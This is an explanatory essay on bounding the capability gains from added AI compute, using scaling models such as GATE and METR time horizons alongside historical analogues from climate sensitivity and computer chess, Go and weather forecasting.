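# How much capability does added compute buy? Bounding AI progress with mechanistic models and historical analogues

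## What is being bounded, and with which tools

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. AI systems have grown more capable as developers used more compute, so many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much more a system can do when its training compute rises, say, tenfold. No single experiment can answer this, because algorithms, data and research staff have grown along with compute, and capability has no agreed unit. Forecasters therefore try to bound the answer, using both models of how AI systems and AI research work and past cases in which something comparable grew, such as the speed of chess computers.

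### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. A thousand of these chips running at full speed would take about four months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training uses compute once, while running the finished system (inference) uses it every time. Extra inference compute can also improve performance, because the system can work longer on a problem or try several answers. GATE assumes that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can substitute for 10 times more training compute, but only over a limited range.

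Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Suppose a laboratory trains one system with 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference year and another with 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, when better methods need only a third as much compute for the same result. Physical compute has risen tenfold and effective compute thirtyfold, to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in reference-year terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms together.

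The idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares the compute needed to train models in 2018 with the compute needed to scale up 2012 models until they performed as well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition of effective compute has to specify the performance metric on which the old and new methods count as equal.

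The gain can also depend on how much compute one starts with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A single multiplier for "better algorithms" is therefore a simplification, which GATE lists among its limitations.

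### The answer depends on the scale

Forecasters measure what a system can do on several scales, and the same tenfold rise in compute looks different on each.

Prediction error, or loss, is a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to a model's size, data or training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use one of the form

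loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold rise in C removes about 30% of the first term and leaves the 1.7 untouched.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a system gets right. It cannot go below zero or above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as systems improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between systems' scores are meaningful.

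Elo ratings, which come from chess, work in a similar way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the higher-rated player's expected share of the game points, about 64% for a lead of 100 rating points and 91% for a lead of 400.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long a system can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

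*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for converting between several of these scales. It fits a capability score to 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models that share a training recipe. Its average estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. A benchmark score is an S-shaped function of capability, and the time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

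The table applies these formulas to three successive tenfold increases in compute, with algorithms held fixed. The benchmark is hypothetical and of medium difficulty. The prediction errors come from the separate formula above, starting at 10²² FLOP.

| Scale | Start | 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1.24 | 1.63 | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| 50% time horizon | 1 min | 4.2 min | 17 min | 72 min |
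| Benchmark score | 3% | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| Prediction error | 2.12 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.84 |

The capability score rises in equal steps, and the time horizon multiplies by 4.2 with each step. The benchmark score rises fastest in the middle and then levels off near its maximum, while the error falls by less each time. All the rows are compatible with one underlying process, because a straight line on one scale becomes a curve on another when the conversion between them is nonlinear. Read alone, the last two rows could suggest that added compute no longer helps, and the second could suggest that returns are growing explosively.

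The numbers are illustrative. Ho and colleagues had only three families of Llama models to estimate the effect of compute, and the multiple for the time horizon ranges from about 2.8 to 5.5 depending on which family is used.

No one scale is the correct measure of capability. A capability score has no natural zero or unit, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on the Epoch index or in Elo points. A time horizon has both, which is much of its appeal, but the same multiple need not represent the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

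The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Answering the tenfold question therefore requires specifying the scale and, for a time horizon, the kind of task.

### Direct and total response

More compute can raise capability in two ways. Developers can use it to train a larger system with existing methods, and they can also use it to run more experiments and find better methods. The direct response is the capability gained from more compute with algorithms held fixed. The total response also includes the gain from algorithmic progress that the compute makes possible.

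A laboratory about to buy chips for one larger training run wants to know the direct response, since its methods will change little before the run starts. A government considering slowing the global supply of chips needs the total response, because scarcer chips would mean years of smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

Economists express such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. The elasticity is the slope of the line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, includes a simple case in which the elasticity is one half, so quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress.

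Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, wrote down a model that links the two responses. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute spent on experiments, and improvement gets harder as the easy ideas run out. One parameter, λ, stands for how strongly experiments speed up progress, and another, β, for how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grows steadily for long enough, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. When training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that

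total elasticity = direct elasticity × (1 + λ/β).

If the direct elasticity is 0.5 and λ/β is 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then ten times the compute with fixed algorithms multiplies the time horizon by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Once algorithms have caught up with the added compute, they are also ten times as efficient, so effective compute has risen a hundredfold and the time horizon tenfold. Both figures are correct for the same increase in compute, but the second is about three times the first because it includes the improvement in algorithms.

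The size of that gap depends on the assumption that experimental compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, and in an appendix they let the number of researchers affect progress too. If people and compute matter equally and the number of researchers stays the same, the tenfold gain in the example shrinks to about 5.6-fold.

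*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, predicts that limits on compute will slow their growth somewhat, but will also push developers to invest more in algorithms, which would partly offset the slowdown. Scarce compute would then allow fewer experiments in algorithmic research while drawing more money into it. We need data as well as theory to determine which effect is stronger.

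### Mechanistic models and historical analogues

A mechanistic model derives an outcome from a stated account of how the parts of a system work, with parameters that researchers can estimate. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues are one example, and GATE is a larger one. GATE models how spending on chips and research raises effective compute, and how effective compute raises the share of human work tasks that AI can do. That share barely changes until effective compute passes a threshold. Each tenfold rise after that automates an equal slice of the tasks that remained at the threshold, until AI can do them all. GATE calls the distance between the threshold and full automation the "FLOP gap". If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and the gap spans four tenfold rises, each rise adds 22.5 percentage points. If the gap spans eight, each rise adds about 11.

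The model shows exactly where the width of the gap enters the calculation and how much the results depend on it. It can also trace the effects of situations that have never occurred, such as a sudden halt in chip supply. But it cannot determine how wide the gap is, so users of GATE choose the value from a broad range.

A historical analogue is a past process similar enough to the one being forecast that its measured behaviour can inform a parameter. Its strength is that its values really occurred, but an analogue alone doesn't show which of its features carry over. For example, chess programs became stronger as computers became faster, and the record shows how much strength they gained per doubling of speed. Judging whether that figure is relevant to language models requires at least a rough account of the mechanism that produced it.

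Forecasters combine mechanistic models with historical analogues because the model identifies which parameter matters and the analogue shows what values it has taken elsewhere. GATE's treatment of research is an example. Its equation for the growth of hardware and software efficiency comes from an economic theory of growth that researchers first applied to overall productivity and later adapted to particular technologies. The equation has a parameter for whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, and the history of other technologies provides candidate values.

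A forecaster who uses both mechanistic models and historical analogues can still go wrong, because a model with enough free parameters can fit nearly any historical data. One safeguard is retrodiction, which means testing the model on past data not used to set its parameters.

### Forcing, identification and natural experiments

Whether a past record can yield a value depends on how the push and the response came about. Climate scientists call a push from outside a system a forcing. A forcing is known when they can measure its size separately from the response, as they can with the heat that added carbon dioxide traps.

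Compute is the closest thing in AI to a climate forcing, an outside driver of change, and it can at least be counted. But it is only partly external, because investors pay for more chips when the last generation of systems did well. GATE includes this feedback loop, in which automation raises output and some of that output is reinvested in AI. Capability, the response to compute, is harder to measure. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Keeling Curve plots a physical quantity, whereas each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and model.

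Identification is the question of whether data can separate the effect of one cause from the effects of others that changed with it. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best systems rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Suppose compute quadrupled every year over the same period. Compute might then explain 0.25 units of the yearly gain and algorithms 0.30, or compute might explain 0.45 and algorithms 0.10. Both splits fit the record perfectly, but if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 0.30 units a year under the first and 0.10 under the second. If the algorithmic gains themselves came from experiments on ever more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress would fade towards zero. More years of the same steady growth would not show which of these accounts is right.

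It helps when compute varies independently of the other causes. Researchers can arrange this by training a family of models with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, as Ho and colleagues did to get their estimate. Because the recipe stays the same, such a comparison can identify only the direct response to compute.

A natural experiment is an event that changes one input for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can measure that input's effect. An earthquake that shut a large chip factory would qualify. A ban on chip exports would be a poorer case if a government imposed it because AI was advancing quickly. A shortage of a few months would let researchers measure roughly the direct effect of having less compute, but they would need a long one to learn how far algorithmic progress depends on compute.

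### What counts as a bound

A bound can be a range with a stated probability. Ho and colleagues, for example, give their trend a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. A bound can also be a limit that holds only if a stated assumption does. GATE caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, assuming that chips reach the theoretical best efficiency of present technology and use 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons, as long as compute remains the bottleneck in algorithmic research.

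A probability range should occasionally miss the true value, and a forecaster can check over many forecasts whether it misses as often as stated. A conditional limit can't be checked this way, because the true value may lie anywhere once the limit's assumption fails. Many published ranges mix the two forms, giving a probability calculated within a model but no probability that the model is right.

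## Climate sensitivity: a response bounded with known forcings

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature once the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air has doubled and the climate has settled. No single experiment can measure it, just as none can measure the effect of added compute. Climate scientists have been narrowing it down from indirect evidence since the 1970s. This is the most developed case of bounding a response, because they can work out most of the forcing without using temperature data.

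*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) draws on the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. For practical reasons, it estimates a quantity closely related to equilibrium sensitivity. This quantity is the final warming projected from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of CO₂, halved to give a figure per doubling. In long simulations, the equilibrium figure averages about 6% higher, give or take 20%, so the two are roughly interchangeable.

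Neither figure is meant to include the slow growth and retreat of ice sheets. Earth system sensitivity is the response with such slow changes included. Similarly, the total response to compute includes a slow part, algorithmic progress, that the direct response leaves out.

### From watts to degrees

Scientists measure a climate forcing in watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. CO₂ absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space, and physicists can calculate how much it absorbs at each wavelength. Doubling CO₂ immediately traps an extra 2.9 watts per square metre. Within a few months the stratosphere cools and sends less heat to space, which adds 0.9. Quick adjustments of clouds, water vapour and the land surface add about 0.2. The total is 4.0 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 3.5 to 4.5.

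None of these steps relies on an observed rise in surface temperature. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes the same separation in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, which defines forcing to include the quick adjustments but exclude the response of the surface temperature.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, about 3.2 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, the surface would warm by 4.0 ÷ 3.2, or 1.25 °C, before the extra heat loss balanced the forcing. But warming also causes changes that affect the heat balance in turn, which climate scientists call feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and sea ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, and clouds change too. On balance the feedbacks reduce the extra heat that the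 planet loses per degree, so it has to warm further:

sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ ÷ net heat loss per degree

The table adds the feedbacks one at a time, using the central estimates of Sherwood and colleagues.

| Feedbacks included | Net heat loss (watts per square metre per degree) | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 1.3 °C |
| Water vapour and the change of temperature with height | 2.05 | 2.0 °C |
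| Also snow and sea ice | 1.75 | 2.3 °C |
| Also clouds | 1.30 | 3.1 °C |

The cloud feedback is less than half the size of the water vapour feedback (0.45 watts against 1.15), yet it adds slightly more warming in this table because it comes in a later row. The order of the rows is arbitrary, but a given reduction in heat loss causes more warming when less heat loss remains.

### Evidence from physical processes

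For the first line of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback from satellite observations, basic theory, global climate models and detailed cloud simulations. This method needs no past episode of warming, because the forcing is the calculated 4.0 watts.

Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty. Their feedback is estimated at 0.45 watts per square metre per degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within 0.33 of the estimate. The estimate sums six kinds of cloud change. Low clouds over tropical oceans probably thin as the sea warms and let in more sunlight, which adds 0.25 to the feedback. The spreading tops of tropical storm clouds probably shrink and let out more heat, which subtracts 0.20, with an uncertainty just as large. Cloud and other feedbacks together give a median sensitivity of 3.1 °C,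 with a two-thirds chance that the true value is between 2.3 and 4.6 °C.

Adding up feedbacks could miss one that nobody has thought of. Satellite data provide a check, since the planet's heat loss varies with its temperature from year to year. Several studies of this variation found a net loss of 1.1 to 1.3 watts per degree, close to the sum of 1.30. But one estimate, based on data from 2001 to 2013, fell from 1.18 to 0.27 when two more years were added. *Understanding Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity Using Observations of Earth's Energy Budget* (Loeb, Su and Kato, 2016) explains that feedbacks depend on where the warming occurs, so short records have constrained them only weakly.

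Researchers have also tried to estimate sensitivity by observing features of today's climate that correlate with it across climate models. Sherwood and colleagues report that four out of five such correlations found in older models had no predictive skill in the next generation. They left this kind of evidence out of their main calculation.

### The warming since the nineteenth century

Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018 the Earth's surface warmed by about 1.03 °C. The planet has not yet caught up with the forcing, because the oceans are still absorbing heat, at a rate about 0.6 watts per square metre higher than at the start. Subtracting that imbalance leaves the part of the forcing that the warming has already offset:

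sensitivity = 4.0 × warming ÷ (forcing − imbalance)

The greenhouse part of the forcing is fairly well known. Scientists have accurate figures for past CO₂ concentrations and can convert them into watts with the same physics as before. CO₂ contributed 1.7 watts over the period and other long-lived greenhouse gases 1.0. The main uncertainty is in aerosols, particles from pollution and other sources that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. The central estimate of their forcing is about −1.2 watts, but the 90% range runs from −3.15 to −0.37. At the strong end of that range, aerosols would have cancelled all the greenhouse forcing.

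With all forcings included, the central estimate of the forcing is 1.83 watts, for which the formula gives a sensitivity of about 3.3 °C. With the same observed warming, using the aerosol estimate from the IPCC's 2013 assessment raises the forcing to 2.27 watts and lowers the sensitivity to 2.5 °C. Reducing the forcing by the same amount, to 1.39 watts, would raise the sensitivity to 5.2 °C.

Sherwood and colleagues used only estimates of aerosol forcing built up from physical processes and observations of the particles and clouds themselves. They did not narrow the range by working out how much aerosol cooling best fits the observed warming, because the estimate of the forcing would then have depended on the response, which is circular. The resulting range was very wide. Once they had combined all their evidence, what they knew about sensitivity narrowed the estimate of the past forcing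 more than the past forcing narrowed the estimate of sensitivity.

A second error comes from where warming has occurred. Warming in the western tropical Pacific leads to more low cloud, which reflects sunlight, while warming in the eastern Pacific reduces low cloud. So far the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little. If they catch up, as climate models and evidence from past climates suggest, clouds will dampen warming less than they have so far. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. When Sherwood and colleagues corrected for it, the sensitivity that best fits the record rose from 2.5 to 3.8 °C. The size of the correction is uncertain because it comes largely from climate models that don't fully reproduce the observed pattern.

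The record is still good evidence against low values. The Earth has already warmed by about a degree under a forcing smaller than that of doubled CO₂, and more warming is to come, so a sensitivity of 1.5 °C or less is very hard to defend. But the record barely limits high values, because strong aerosol cooling or a large pattern effect could have hidden a high sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues found that even 20 °C was compatible with this evidence alone.

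### The last ice age and warmer periods

About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the climate stayed roughly stable for thousands of years. The planet was close to balance, so the calculation needs no correction for heat going into the oceans. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that CO₂ was at 190 parts per million, compared with 284 in 1850.

Sherwood and colleagues put the total forcing, relative to the preindustrial climate, at −8.4 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 2. Lower greenhouse gas concentrations account for only 3.1 watts of this. Ice sheets, which reflected sunlight and raised the land surface, account for 3.2, and changes in vegetation for 1.1. Researchers reconstruct the ice sheets mainly from past sea levels and the vegetation from fossil pollen. Dust in the air accounts for about 1.0, with an uncertainty as large as the estimate,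 because detailed dust records exist for only a few places.

The temperature is also uncertain, because researchers have to infer it from proxies, such as the remains of marine organisms whose chemistry varied with water temperature. Published estimates of the cooling run from about 3 to 7 °C, and Sherwood and colleagues use 5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A cooling of 5 °C gives a sensitivity of 4.0 × 5 ÷ 8.4, or 2.4 °C. The ice age is the strongest evidence against high values because, by the same calculation, a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would have made it about 9.5 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, well outside the range of the proxy estimates.

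Ice sheets and CO₂ both responded to temperature as the ice age developed, so they were not purely external forcings. The method still works because it uses the size of each forcing, whatever its cause, and researchers can estimate that size without assuming a sensitivity. It does assume that a watt from ice sheets has about the same effect as a watt from CO₂. Climate scientists can add up very different causes in watts, but forecasters of technology have no such common unit.

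A more serious difficulty is that an ice-age climate may respond differently from today's, because feedbacks from snow, ice and clouds can change strength as the planet warms. If the climate is more sensitive in warm states, the simple figure of 2.4 °C understates the present sensitivity. *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse* (Anagnostou, John and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in the Eocene, a hot period that ended about 34 million years ago. Sherwood and colleagues therefore allowed the feedbacks to vary with temperature in their ice-age calculation.

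Researchers also used a warm period about three million years ago. The continuous ice-core record covers only 800,000 years, so the CO₂ level for that time has to come from proxies as well. They can check one of these proxies, based on boron isotopes, against the air bubbles in the ice for the period that both cover. The proxies for the warm period are mostly different from those for the ice age, so the errors in the two sets should be largely independent.

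### Multiplying likelihoods

Each line of evidence gives every possible sensitivity a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity had that value. When the errors in two lines are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so a value remains plausible only if every line gives it a reasonably high likelihood.

Suppose one method estimates a net heat loss of 1.1 watts per degree and another estimates 1.5, each with a bell-shaped error and a standard deviation of 0.4. Multiplying the two likelihood curves gives a narrower bell curve centred halfway between them, with a standard deviation of 0.4 divided by the square root of two, or about 0.28.

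| | Net heat loss | Sensitivity, two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1.1 ± 0.40 | 2.7 to 5.7 °C |
| Second estimate | 1.5 ± 0.40 | 2.1 to 3.6 °C |
| Combined | 1.3 ± 0.28 | 2.5 to 3.9 °C |

Combining the two estimates lowers the likelihood of extreme values the most. For example, a sensitivity of 8 °C corresponds to a heat loss of 0.5 watts. It is 0.37 times as likely as the combined central value of 3.1 °C under the first estimate, 0.05 times as likely under the second, and 0.018 times as likely under both together.

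The gain from combining two methods depends on how independent their errors are. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation would be 0.35 instead of 0.28. If the errors were identical, as when reading the same faulty thermometer twice, combining the results would bring no improvement. Sherwood and colleagues judged their three lines of evidence largely independent, but they used climate models to interpret all three and acknowledged that a mistake in the models could affect every line in the same direction.

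The upper end of the range is the hardest to lower, because sensitivity is a fixed forcing divided by an uncertain heat loss. A heat loss of 1.3 watts gives a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. If the true heat loss is 0.4 watts higher, the sensitivity falls to 2.4 °C, but if it is 0.4 watts lower, the sensitivity rises to 4.4 °C. Errors of 0.8 watts give 1.9 and 8 °C. Ruling out high sensitivities therefore requires measuring a small heat loss very precisely. The warming record adds little, for the reasons given above, so much of the constraint has to come from the ice-age evidence.

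The result also depends somewhat on the prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues started by treating all strengths of each feedback as equally likely. They also tried treating all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally likely, which favours high values. The choice of prior still matters because the evidence on climate sensitivity is imprecise.

### How the range has moved since 1979

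In 1979 the Charney report, from a committee of the US National Research Council, estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C but gave no probability for that range. Later assessments added one and eventually narrowed the range.

| Assessment | Two-thirds range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, no probability stated | none |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | – |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 2.3 to 4.7 °C |
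| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0 °C | 2.0 to 5.0 °C |

The IPCC calls its narrower range "likely" and its wider one "very likely". Its Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave a best estimate of 3 °C. It has high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the upper end. The IPCC gives only one-sided limits when it uses either the warming record or past climates alone.

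When Sherwood and colleagues changed the prior and other assumptions, their two-thirds range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and their 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. They advise more caution about the 90% range. Such ranges depend partly on judgement, because experts had to decide how large many of the errors could be.

Most of the narrowing since 1979 has come from raising the lower end of the range. Sherwood and colleagues attribute this to agreement between largely independent lines of evidence and to a better understanding of feedbacks, especially those of low clouds. Sensitivity estimates from global climate models have not converged in the same way, and they varied more in the newest generation the assessment considered than in the previous one.

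### The dispute over higher values

Some climate scientists think the accepted range is too low. The best known, James Hansen of Columbia University, proposed a value of 4.8 °C with several colleagues in 2023, based largely on past climates. Scientific American's *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More Strongly Than We Thought* reports that they prefer this evidence because current models may not represent all the relevant feedbacks accurately.

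Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, claim more than 99% confidence that sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C. They also argue that the IPCC relies too heavily on global climate models and that, contrary to its best estimate, aerosol cooling grew stronger between 1970 and 2005. The claims about sensitivity and aerosols support each other, because if aerosols offset more of the greenhouse forcing, a smaller net forcing produced the observed warming, and sensitivity must be higher.

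That level of confidence is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty in the ice-age evidence. In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2013) had earlier estimated a sensitivity of 3 ± 1 °C from the warming after the last ice age. They called the error substantial and partly subjective because the ice-age temperature was poorly defined.

There is also newer evidence for lower values. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) corrected ice-age estimates for the pattern effect, which Sherwood and colleagues had not done because they lacked reliable maps of past temperatures. Rovang gives the resulting range as 2.1 to 4.1 °C in *Climate Sensitivity*, a blog review of the dispute. In *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate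 sensitivity*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) reach a moderate value from observations of ice in clouds.

Studies have drawn different conclusions about sensitivity from recent measurements of the planet's energy imbalance. According to Rovang, a 2025 paper by Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the rise in the imbalance between 2001 and 2023. In 2026 Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen compared the same observations with many runs of each model. Models with sensitivities between 3 and 5 °C matched the size of the imbalance well, but not its trend. Bimpiri and colleagues thought natural variability or errors in the forcings were a more plausible explanation for the trend than an underestimated sensitivity.

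Rovang concludes that most of the serious disagreement now lies between about 3 and 4 °C, where several of the published ranges overlap. Looking for overlap is a rough substitute for multiplying likelihoods and ignores shared errors and the chance that a range is wrong. The 3 to 4 °C range also excludes Hansen's central estimate.

The next few years of warming may not show whether climate sensitivity is high. A comment on justdean, Rovang's blog, compares Hansen's forecast of about 1.7 °C of warming for 2027 with a forecast of 1.61 °C from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who used a statistical model. The gap is about 0.1 °C. Sherwood and colleagues estimate that natural variability alone shifts the difference between averages over one or two decades by about 0.08 °C, and single years vary more. Better independent estimates of aerosol cooling and of the pattern effect would do more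 to rule high sensitivities in or out.

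## Computer chess, Go and weather forecasting

Computer chess is one of the best places to measure what added compute does, because programmers can run an old program on a computer 200 times as fast and see how much better it plays. Chess also has a rating scale that players already agreed on and a record of computer play going back to the 1950s.

### Five fields over several decades

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of performance and computing power in five fields and estimates how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

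| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real molecules, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of drilled wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

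The chess data cover 31 programs, from one on an IBM mainframe in 1957 to the world championship program Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Over that time computing power grew about 100 million-fold, or 38% a year, and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go, across 104 observations for Go.

The other estimates need more caution. Protein folding has only five observations, so one unusual result could change the slope greatly. The estimate for BP, a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power, is adjusted for a downward trend. With the same computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out, so the company would have had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep the rate steady. Gains of 43 points also can't continue for long, because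 a success rate can't exceed 100%. Other oil companies had substantially different results.

Outside chess and Go, weather forecasting has the clearest mechanism linking compute to capability. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes, along with the time step, takes 16 times as many calculations. Forecasters therefore need large increases in compute for modest increases in detail.

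Thompson and colleagues say that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. They describe the evidence for each field as correlational, and they defend causal language only in a later analysis of all five fields together. They leave labour out of their equation because it changed little. The US weather agency, for example, had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015. But algorithms improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone can't separate the effect of computing power from the effect of better algorithms.

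### How speed becomes playing strength

A traditional chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the position at the end of each line, and works backwards to find the best first move. A typical position has about 38 possible moves, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Each additional ply (one move by one player) that the program looks ahead therefore multiplies the number of positions by about 38.

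Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of moves a chess program effectively has to consider in each position to about six. The program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. Even so, looking four plies further requires examining about 1,300 times as many positions.

This arithmetic gives the extra speed needed to search each additional ply, but programmers had to measure how much each ply improved play. Around 1980 the builders of Belle, a chess computer at Bell Laboratories, had it play against itself at different depths. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If one extra ply takes six times the speed, ten times the speed adds about 1.3 plies, or 257 points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, used the rounder figure of 200 points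 per tenfold increase in speed when it planned its hardware. Both figures are close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues later found in the historical record.

The team used the value of a ply to estimate how fast a machine must be to match Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In 1989 Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same people. He was rated about 350 points higher, and the team added 200 because he had studied the machine's games. Making up 550 points would take three more plies, which requires 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would have to search at least 150 million. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 while evaluating 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*.

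This forecast combined a mechanism, the growing amount of computation each extra ply requires, with a measured record of the rating points gained per ply. It turned out very well, although one six-game match is a weak test. The team had also given the new machine far more chess knowledge, so speed produced only part of the gain. The team's forecast of speed was much worse. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected a machine that searched about a billion positions a second to play its first game in 1992.

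The team also had to decide whether to trust the Belle data, in which each extra ply beyond eight had added less and less playing strength. Two faster machines, Deep Thought and its rival Hitech, both played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Belle's designers had not optimised it for higher speeds, that later programs concentrated their search on promising lines, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge. If so, the slowdown was partly due to limits in Belle's design that later designers overcame.

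### A straight line in Elo is a power law in odds

Thompson and colleagues contrast their results with standard economic theory, which usually assumes a power law: output is proportional to an input raised to some fixed power. In their data, computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to improve in equal steps. For the two games, though, this contrast comes largely from the choice of scale, because Elo ratings are themselves logarithmic. The formula is

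odds = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

where the odds are the stronger player's expected share of the points divided by the weaker player's, with a draw counting as half a point each. A lead of 242 points gives odds of 10^0.605, or about 4 to 1. The table shows what the historical slope implies for two players who differ only in computing power.

| Advantage in computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
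|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

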